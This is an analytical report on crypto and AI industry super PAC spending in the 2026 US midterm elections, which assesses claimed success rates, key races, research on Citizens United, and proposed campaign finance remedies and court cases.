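On the morning of the election, White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) matched the super PACs' independent expenditures to individual races. White found $249.5 million in spending across 171 contests, apparently counting a seat's primary and general election separately. Crypto groups had spent $170.5 million of this and AI groups $79 million.

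She then sorted the contests by how competitive they were. For general elections, she used ratings from the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates congressional races, and counted contests rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" as competitive. For primaries, she looked at how close the polls were.

| Type of contest | Number | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 44 | $179.9 million | 72% |
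| Backing a likely winner | 20 | $25 million | 10% |
| Backing a safe winner | 105 | $43.9 million | 18% |
| Backing an underdog | 2 | $0.7 million | under 1% |

White sorted the November races before anyone had counted the votes, so hindsight could not influence which ones she called competitive. One weakness of her method is that ratings and polls already reflect money a super PAC has spent. If early spending turned a close race into a safe one, White would count the super PAC as having backed a sure winner and give its money no credit.

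### Fairshake's 92 percent

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or roughly 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split that record by type of race. Fairshake won 74 of 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite. In competitive races it won 10 of 18, or 56 percent. (Her figures add up to 84 of 92. The small difference from Fairshake's count may come from races that were still undecided.)

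The 74 easy wins almost guarantee a high success rate. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, it would still have won 80 percent overall. If it had won half of them, as expected by chance, the rate would have been 90 percent. Fairshake could therefore have reported nearly the same rate even if its money had no effect.

Counting dollars gives a very different picture. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

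Backing favorites does not cost much. Crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, and the median amount per seat fell from $817,000 in 2024 to $367,000 in 2026. Fairshake had also claimed a 91 percent success rate in 2024. White found a similar pattern that year among the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

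Reuters reporters Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, found much the same thing the morning after the election. Fairshake had won 29 of the 34 races it spent on, with several still uncalled, but only three of the six House races where it spent $1 million or more. Super PACs spend more when a race is close, so this doesn't mean that the spending hurt its candidates.

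### Sherrod Brown's return

Fairshake had helped defeat Brown in 2024. In 2026, Brown ran against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, for Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had vacated. Crypto groups spent more on this race than the industry had ever spent on one, and nearly five times as much as on their next largest race of the cycle. Brown won decisively, according to Lang and Price.

News organizations gave different figures for crypto spending on the Ohio race. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown. These add up to the $64 million in White's tracker, so most of the money "against Brown" promoted his opponent. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico figure of $55 million. That is probably Fairshake's share alone, because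 White puts the network's losses in Ohio and two much cheaper House races at $58.6 million. If so, other crypto committees spent about $9 million.

After Brown's defeat in 2024, Coinbase's Brian Armstrong said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." Brown's victory in Ohio in 2026 shows that this isn't always true. But neither result shows how much difference the industry's money made. In 2026 Brown was running in a very good year for Democrats, and he might have won by more if the industry had stayed out.

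The table lists the 12 competitive November races that had a result by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The amounts include some primary spending.

| Race | Crypto and AI money | Candidate it favored | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million | Jon Husted (R) | Sherrod Brown (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $14.1 million | Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
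| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Wisconsin 1st District | $1.9 million | Bryan Steil (R) | Mitchell Berman (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1.8 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $1.6 million | Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Texas Senate | $1.4 million | Ken Paxton (R) | James Talarico (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $1.2 million | Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
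| North Carolina 1st District | $1.1 million | Split between the sides | Don Davis (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $0.9 million | Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Maine Senate | $0.8 million | Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $0.1 million | Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |

The super PACs' candidates lost nine of the 12 races, and all nine were Republicans. The simplest explanation is that crypto and AI groups backed Republicans in a year that favored Democrats. Crypto groups had made this more likely by going from spending about $10 million each to help two Democrats win Senate races in 2024 to spending no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a 2026 general election.

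Most of these races also provide little evidence about the power of money, because the industries spent so little on them. Outside Ohio and South Carolina, they spent a total of about $8 million on the five Senate races and two House races they lost.

Ohio also dominates the totals in dollars, and the industries' results look poor mainly because of their expensive defeat there. White calculated that about $74 million of the $92.4 million spent on competitive November races had gone to losing campaigns. Without Ohio, that falls to roughly $10 million of $28 million.

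Nebraska's Senate race was the crypto industry's one large success in a competitive general election. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, and said it was the biggest spender in the race. Osborn had spoken positively of crypto, but his opponent, Pete Ricketts, already sat on the Senate Banking Committee and had voted for the industry's main bill. Ricketts won despite an unexpectedly strong challenge. If crypto money changed the outcome of any Senate race in November, it was probably this one, though Ricketts also had the advantages of being a Republican incumbent in Nebraska.

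### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

AI groups' most expensive fight was in the June 23 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's Think Big attacked him, while Public First and Chris Larsen's super PAC supported him.

Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 11 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

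Published figures for the AI money in this race range from $21 million to $27 million, but most of them fit together:

- **Against Bores.** Six days before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put Leading the Future's spending at $7.6 million. The later total was $8.15 million, according to FEC data cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.
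- **For Bores.** The same data show $19.26 million in support. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives only $13 million, because it covers just the Public First network. Most of the other $6 million or so presumably came from Larsen's group.
- **Both sides.** Adding support and opposition gives $27.4 million. Sledge reports $21.3 million because he counts only Leading the Future and Public First. Subtracting the $8.15 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches NOTUS.

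One figure doesn't fit. Stan says Public First spent about $15 million, perhaps because that number includes some spending by allied groups.

AI groups spent more than twice as much to help Bores as to stop him, so it would be misleading to say that AI money beat him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher also had plenty of help from outside the industry, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and that observers had expected him to win.

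Leading the Future gained little on policy from Bores's defeat. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin favors AI safety rules, so he has a reason to describe the attacks as a failure. Bores also had $19 million of advertising supporting him, and nobody can tell how much of his rise came from the backlash rather than the ads. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

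Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is not only about the candidates but also "about sending a signal to other politicians." Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support.

It is unclear which lesson legislators took from the results. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had clashed with the White House over his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race in Utah after openly criticizing AI super PACs.

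### South Carolina and the retreat from close races

Among competitive general elections, AI groups spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including what the groups spent on Graham's primary runoff. Later filings may explain the difference.

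Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry's support had evidently become something an opponent could campaign against, though it is unclear how many votes the nickname changed.

Some evidence points to a wider backlash. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, according to Stan. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites. Both findings could be right if people care a lot about a data center near them and much less about federal AI policy.

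AI groups mostly avoided close races in the fall, though South Carolina was an exception. Using FEC records and independent race ratings, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and ended up spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

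Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Claypool similarly said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." That is probably part of the explanation, but AI groups also had ordinary reasons to prefer primaries. Fewer people vote in them, so each dollar can have more effect. A close general election also forces a group to choose between the parties, which is awkward for a network that wants allies in both.

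In October, before the general election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. At that point he could only have been judging the primaries and the public reaction. The remark was still striking, because the president of his company, OpenAI, was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

### What the industries said

Fairshake emphasized its success rate and the Nebraska race. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the network was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle." He also said members of Congress now had a choice between protecting "consumers and American jobs" and fighting progress. According to White, Fairshake said much less about Ohio.

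Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said before the results that crypto's position had changed like "night and day" in two years. Congress had passed a law to promote stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the dollar, and this supports his claim. But he also expected Democrats to investigate Trump's crypto business if they won.

In private, the industry seems to have been more worried. Two weeks after the election, Politico reported that crypto lobbyists were scrambling to repair relations with Democrats, according to Political Wire. The lobbyists met resentment over the campaign against Brown, and people in the industry were debating whether such aggressive spending was wise. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Cowen, saw the results as "souring the political environment for crypto."

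After Bores lost, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Its rival, Public First, called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That interpretation suits Public First and leaves out its own defeats. Most Republicans whom either AI camp backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan.

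### Influence without close wins

Crypto super PACs did better in primaries than in November. White found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, or 64 percent, backed winners. Fairshake won 10 of its 18 competitive races but only one of the four that were general elections, which implies that it won nine of 14 competitive primaries.

In a district or state that one party dominates, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. In Kentucky, crypto groups spent nearly $8 million supporting Andy Barr in the Republican primary for Mitch McConnell's Senate seat. Barr won the primary and then the seat. Voters in November could still choose between the parties, but crypto money had already helped determine the Republican nominee. Claypool's warning is most plausible in races like this.

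Even in primaries, the money often failed. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois. She won the primary by nearly eight points and later won the seat. The groups also failed to stop two Democrats running for House seats in Illinois and Florida. Some progressives beat primary opponents by attacking their ties to crypto, according to Lang and Price.

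White's *Election results* shows that crypto and AI groups spent $133.8 million on primaries for 88 of the seats on the November ballot, and that $96.2 million of it (72 percent) went to the winning side. But the winner was never in doubt in many of those primaries, so the percentage has the same problem as Fairshake's success rate.

Donors can benefit from backing likely winners even if their money doesn't change the result. Crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in safe or fairly safe seats: Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran. All three had voted for the Genius Act, the stablecoin law, and the Clarity Act, the industry's bill on how to regulate crypto markets. White thinks such spending buys or rewards loyalty.

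This is hard to prove because the three lawmakers voted before the money was spent. The spending could have influenced their votes only if they expected a reward, and they may simply have agreed with the industry. But a group that spends $1 million on a grateful member of Congress can reasonably expect that member to take its calls.

Lawmakers' fear of this spending could matter even more, and it doesn't show up in the election results. If a legislator drops a bill because Fairshake might spend $10 million against her, Fairshake doesn't have to spend anything. White writes that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from this fear and that the groups are now much weaker.

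The Clarity Act vote is one indication that the crypto industry's power to intimidate senators was limited even before Brown won. In September 2026, the Senate voted against advancing the bill because Democrats opposed it, even though crypto groups could still have punished them in November and many senators had seen what happened to Brown in 2024.

Grigera Naón reports that crypto groups had roughly $260 million to spend and used a little over $170 million of it. That could leave them with up to $90 million at the start of the 2028 cycle.

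### What the research shows

Researchers can't separate the effect of money in a single election from everything else that happened that year. They can test it better by comparing states. Before 2010, about half the states banned corporations from independent spending on state elections. *Citizens United* ended all those bans at once, so researchers can compare these states with the ones that had no ban. Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, point out that federal elections offer no such comparison, since the ruling applied to all of them.

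The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups of states. Suppose Republicans' chance of winning rose by eight points in states that lost their bans and by six points in the others. Researchers would attribute six of the eight points to the national mood and the other two to the ruling.

The economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams used this method to study more than 38,000 state legislative races between 2000 and 2012. In an op-ed quoted by Election Law Blog, they explained why comparing results before and after the bans ended would not be enough. Republicans gained seats in many states in 2010, perhaps because voters were reacting against the Affordable Care Act, and someone looking only at states that lost their bans could mistake those gains for an effect of corporate money.

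Their first draft found that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning by about two percentage points, according to the abstract on Election Law Blog. A later version compared 22 states that lost bans with 28 that never had them. It found much larger effects in some states, with CBS News reporting increases of 10 points or more in Michigan, Minnesota, Montana and Ohio, and of 15 points in North Carolina and Tennessee.

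Another group of researchers similarly concluded in The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) that the ruling had won Republicans a substantial number of state legislative seats. They counted 23 states with earlier bans, one more than the economists did.

Results for governors' races are less stable. Balles (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens United*, found that the Republican share of television ads rose by 11 percentage points in states that lost their bans, and by 16 points in those where the ban had covered only corporations. The share of attack ads grew by 5.5 points, and the ruling seems to have discouraged some people from taking part in elections. That last finding is close to Claypool's worry about voters, but it concerns participation rather than whether money outweighs votes.

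But an earlier draft by Balles (2022) found no increase in overall advertising or in the Republican share. Both drafts compared the same kinds of states using the same general method. Balles's estimate went from no increase to 11 points in two years, so the result probably depends a lot on choices about data and design.

The legislative studies are also limited because they assume that the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without the ruling. That is a strong assumption for 2010, when Republicans did very well, because states such as Michigan and Ohio may have swung toward them for reasons unrelated to the ruling. The 2012 elections also took place under new district maps, which Republicans had drawn in several of the states with the largest effects.

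The studies also measure the effect of ending a ban, not the effect of a given amount of spending. In many states the ruling freed unions as well as corporations to spend, so the estimates combine the effects of both. State legislative races are usually cheap and get little attention, so outside money is more likely to matter there than in Brown's Ohio race, where voters had known him for decades.

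On balance, the research suggests that corporate money can shift some elections, most likely by a few points on average. The 2026 results are compatible with that, since a few points could have helped Ricketts in Nebraska without being enough to save Husted in a Democratic year. But the main estimates cover only which party wins, so they would show no effect if Fairshake's money replaced one Republican with a friendlier one in a primary, as it tried to do in Kentucky.

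## The proposed remedies and the free-speech objection

Claypool ends his report by asking Congress to cap contributions to super PACs through the Abolish Super PACs Act, make more donors public through the DISCLOSE Act and eventually amend the Constitution to undo *Citizens United*. Congress had adopted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The cap would have removed nearly all of the $517 million. Disclosure would not have removed any of it, and an amendment would only have allowed Congress to ban such contributions later.

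### The Abolish Super PACs Act

A donor may give an ordinary PAC up to $5,000 a year and a super PAC any amount. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Abolish Super PACs Act* would apply the $5,000 limit to both. The bill covers any political committee that makes at least $5,000 in independent expenditures in a year, as well as separate accounts set up for that purpose, so the limit would also apply to hybrid PACs.

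Almost none of the money Claypool counted would be allowed under the cap. The ten largest contributors in his count from crypto, tech and betting gave $262 million, across 29 pairings of company and recipient. At $5,000 a year per pairing for 2025 and 2026, they could have given $290,000, about a tenth of one percent of what they gave.

The Real News Network's *Sanders, Lee move to rein in super PACs amid growing billionaire grip* reports that the $5,000 limit applies to corporations as well as individuals, but corporations might not be able to give even that much. The FEC lets them give to super PACs only because of *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. If the courts abandoned *SpeechNow* to uphold the limit, the older ban on corporate contributions might apply to super PACs again.

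The bill applies only to political committees, so a company could still buy its own ads or pay a nonprofit to run them. Some companies would probably do neither, since an ad from FanDuel would be less persuasive than one from "Win for Pennsylvania." Others would pay a nonprofit, and the public would no longer see those payments.

Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the *Abolish Super PACs Act* (2025) in the U.S. House with six co-sponsors, and it went to the Committee on House Administration. The Senate bill followed on May 20, 2026. Both bills expire in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a new version would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

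The incoming Congress may be more sympathetic. At least 100 of its members refuse corporate PAC money, according to an End Citizens United count reported in TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). Their refusal does not affect the $517 million total, because Claypool did not count corporate PAC donations to candidates.

The legal obstacle is *SpeechNow*, which Congress can't overrule with an ordinary law. Sanders's bill therefore includes an argument that the judges in that case were wrong.

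### The DISCLOSE Act

The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors. The version the Senate considered in 2022 covered companies, unions, super PACs and politically active nonprofits. A group that spent more than $10,000 on elections in a cycle would have had to report everyone who gave it $10,000 or more. The rule would also have applied to money one group passed to another for election spending, so that donors couldn't hide behind a chain of nonprofits.

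This would not have changed the $517 million, because committees had already disclosed all of it. But the nonprofit One Nation would have had to name the donors behind the $35 million it gave the Senate Leadership Fund, and Securing American Greatness would have had to do the same for its $21 million to MAGA Inc. Claypool could then have added any companies among those donors to his total.

The bill might not have required Public First Action to disclose Anthropic's $40 million in donations. The 2022 version would have let a group leave donors out of its disclosures if they had forbidden it in writing to use their money on elections and it kept that money in a separate account. Anthropic says its donations were not for federal elections.

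The House passed an early version in 2010, but it died in the Senate. Besides requiring disclosure, that bill restricted companies with large federal contracts, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rejects challenge to Hawaii campaign finance legislation* (2010). In 2022 the Senate split 49 to 49 along party lines, leaving supporters 11 votes short of ending debate.

Disclosure has the best legal prospects of the three proposals, since the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*. But a disclosure law can still be too broad. In November 2026, 81 percent of Michigan voters approved Proposal 2, which requires groups to disclose their finances if they run issue ads that mention a candidate in any way. The Manchester Mirror's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026) reports that Judge Paul Maloney blocked this requirement for 28 days because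 he thought it would "essentially reach anyone engaged in issue discussion at any time." The 2022 DISCLOSE Act was narrower, but it also covered some ads that never tell people how to vote, so it could face a similar challenge.

### A constitutional amendment

Claypool does not say what the amendment should contain. The best-known proposal, the Democracy for All Amendment, would let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on raising and spending money to influence elections. It would also let them treat corporations differently from people and ban corporate election spending.

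Congress would still have to pass such a ban. Supporters could argue that the old ban, which Congress never repealed, would come back into force, but the courts would have to agree. An amendment ratified in 2025 could therefore have left all $517 million of the spending legal in 2026.

An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 states, so 13 states can block it. The president can't veto it. An amendment of this kind got 54 votes in the Senate in 2014, well short of the 67 it needed. Neither party is close to having 67 senators now.

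Campaign Legal Center also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. In the meantime, it recommends stronger disclosure and better enforcement of the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates, neither of which requires an amendment.

### Would executives give the money instead?

The AI industry's donors are a good test of whether limits on companies would work, because so much of their money already comes from individuals. The table shows how each remedy would affect contributions discussed earlier. The cap column is based on a limit of $5,000 a year for two years, and the last column is based on Congress banning only corporate money after an amendment.

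| Contribution | $5,000 cap | DISCLOSE Act | Ban on corporate money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanDuel and DraftKings to Win for America, $39 million | At most $20,000 | Already public | Illegal |
| Andreessen Horowitz to Leading the Future, $50 million | At most $10,000 | Already public | Possibly legal as the founders' own money |
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future, $25 million | At most $20,000 | Already public | Legal |
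| Anthropic to Public First Action, $40 million | Not covered | Possibly exempt | Depends on whether it covers gifts to nonprofits |

A ban on only corporate money would hardly have affected Leading the Future. Of the $75.1 million it had received by the end of March, the ban might have stopped only Perplexity's $100,000. Even if the Andreessen Horowitz money counted as corporate, the firm's two founders could have written personal checks instead.

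Crypto's owners could also spend their own money, as the Winklevoss twins did in 2024. Betting companies would find it harder to switch from corporate to personal money. Win for America received nothing from individuals, and executives who own only a small part of a business have less reason to spend millions of their own dollars to help it.

A ban on corporate money would therefore favor industries with rich founders. The Abolish Super PACs Act avoids this problem by limiting people and companies alike. But rich donors could still buy ads themselves, since *Buckley* protects an individual's right to spend without limit.

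### *NRSC v. FEC*

The Supreme Court made the proposed remedies harder to achieve on the day Claypool's report came out. Lucas (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Clears Way for Coordination With Candidates, Parties in Fundraising* that the Court decided *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* (*NRSC*) by 6 votes to 3, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh writing for the majority and Justice Elena Kagan dissenting.

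The case was about money a party spends in cooperation with its own candidate, such as on an ad the campaign helped plan. Federal law capped this spending. In the 2024 Senate races, the caps ranged from $123,000 in small states to $3.7 million in the largest, according to Zeale's *Supreme Court to hear GOP challenge to campaign spending caps*. JD Vance, then-Representative Steve Chabot and two Republican campaign committees sued in 2022. They lost in the appeals court, which followed a 2001 Supreme Court decision upholding the caps.

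The Supreme Court overruled that 2001 decision. The earlier ruling had let the government guard against donors' "undue influence" on officeholders, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The new majority allowed limits on campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (money in exchange for an official act) or its appearance.

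Defenders of the caps worried that a donor could get around the limit on giving to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished. The majority answered that other rules already deal with this. If a donor earmarks a gift to the party for one candidate, it counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors and spending.

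Parties can now spend as much as they like in coordination with their candidates. Super PACs still can't coordinate with candidates, and the limits on contributions to candidates and parties remain, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) adds that the ruling does not affect companies' ability to give to outside groups.

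The decision did not directly affect the $517 million. Lawyers at Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*) think it may make parties more appealing to donors, but companies still can't give treasury money to parties. The Court's reasoning matters more, because Claypool mainly objects to undue influence.

### The dispute over Maine's $5,000 cap

Maine already has a law much like the Abolish Super PACs Act. In November 2024, voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on what a person or company may give a PAC for independent expenditures in state and local races, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Two PACs sued, and in July 2025 Magistrate Judge Karen Wolf permanently blocked the limit. She concluded that *Citizens United* rules out such limits (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine’s New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*).

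The cap's sponsors had hoped for a lawsuit. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose nonprofit Equal Citizens helped propose the measure, wants the Supreme Court to decide whether *SpeechNow* was right, according to *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine’s ongoing legal battle* (Davis, 2026). *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Boston heard the case in late July 2026. The court seems not to have ruled yet.

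The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes campaign finance limits, represents the PACs. It argues that independent election spending is protected speech, which the government may restrict only to prevent corruption. In *NRSC*, the Court struck down limits on spending that parties coordinate with candidates. Super PACs can't coordinate with candidates, so the institute considers the case for limiting them even weaker.

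The institute's lawyer, Charles Miller, also relies on Kavanaugh's statement in *NRSC* that super PACs "have a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money," and concludes in his filing, "Game over."

Lessig replied that the institute was confusing expenditures with contributions. *NRSC* concerned what parties spend, and the Court has generally allowed limits on what donors give. A senator who promised a company a vote in exchange for giving $10 million to a friendly super PAC would be making a corrupt bargain, even if the super PAC never spoke to the senator. Sanders makes the same argument in his bill and says that prosecutors in several states have brought cases over bribes directed to super PACs.

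Lessig seems right that a contribution can be corrupt even if the spending it funds is independent. The comparison with parties is also weaker than the institute suggests, because donors to parties face contribution limits and donors to super PACs don't. But Kavanaugh's remark about super PACs covers receiving money as well as spending it. The remark wasn't necessary to decide the case, so it doesn't settle the question. Five other justices joined his opinion, though, so Lessig will probably have trouble finding five votes.

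Claypool and the Campaign Legal Center object more broadly that unlimited money gives a few companies and rich people far too much say in what the government does. Sanders's bill offers some support for this with figures showing that the top 1 percent of individual super PAC donors supplied 77 percent of the money from individuals in 2012 and 97 percent in 2024. *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, from the Washington ethics watchdog CREW, adds that the safeguards the Court expected to keep corporate spending in check have failed.

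A defender of the current rules could reply that money buys a chance to persuade people, and that Ohio voters elected Sherrod Brown despite $64 million in crypto spending. That is a fair point about well-known candidates in expensive races, but it is less convincing about primaries, or about lawmakers who change their position to avoid being attacked. Under *NRSC*, though, the government can't limit campaign money to prevent undue influence, even if there is proof that it exists. Critics have to show a risk of quid pro quo corruption, persuade the Court to change its mind, or amend the Constitution.

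### Changing what corporations may do

Some states have tried to restrict political spending by particular kinds of companies. Michigan's Proposal 2 also bars regulated utilities, major state contractors and their executives from making political contributions. The utilities DTE Energy and Consumers Energy have sued, but Maloney has not blocked that part. According to Erikson (2026), in *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*, a federal court permanently blocked important parts of Maine's ban on election spending by companies under foreign government influence.

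Hawaii and Montana have tried a more ambitious approach, which is to leave election spending out of the powers they grant corporations. Supporters argue that states can do this because they create corporations and define their powers. They say this takes away no right, because a company can't have a right to do something it has no power to do. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, designed the plan. It failed to advance in 13 of the 14 states whose legislatures considered it in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* (2026).

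Hawaii was the exception. Its Act 11, signed on May 14, 2026, covers businesses and nonprofits, including out-of-state companies that operate there, and takes effect in July 2027. The Institute for Free Speech sued in June on behalf of the Grassroot Institute, a Hawaii think tank. It argues in Aloha State Daily's *Pipikaula Corner* (2026) that the law is so broad that a group could break it by publishing research that mentions an elected official's position. The US Chamber of Commerce filed its own suit in September. By mid-November, the judge hearing both cases had not ruled on either request to block the law (Wing, 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*).

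The state's defense was awkward from the start because Attorney General Anne Lopez, a defendant in both suits, had been among the critics who raised constitutional objections before the bill passed. One objection was that a state can't make a company give up one right to exercise another.

Montana voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, with about 65 percent of the vote, and the state Republican Party and other groups challenged it in federal court, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *The Montana Plan Passed. Then Came The Lawsuit*. A company that violates the measure can lose its right to do business in Montana, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *Proposed 2026 Ballot Issues*. The US Supreme Court had already struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending in 2012, without hearing oral argument.

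Supporters were somewhat encouraged in April, when Montana's supreme court let the initiative go to a vote. Moore says the ruling was the first by any court to accept that changing a corporation's powers differs from restricting its rights. But the court left the constitutional questions for later. The US Supreme Court may see little difference between the two, since both would prevent a company from buying a political ad.

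Even if the laws survive, they would affect only elections in those two states, so most of the $517 million would still be legal, but they could matter a great deal in a particular race. Backers of a 2025 draft of the Montana initiative wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) that it would end corporate spending on both state and federal elections in Montana. Former senator Jon Tester, whose 2024 race the crypto industry had threatened to enter, endorsed the plan.
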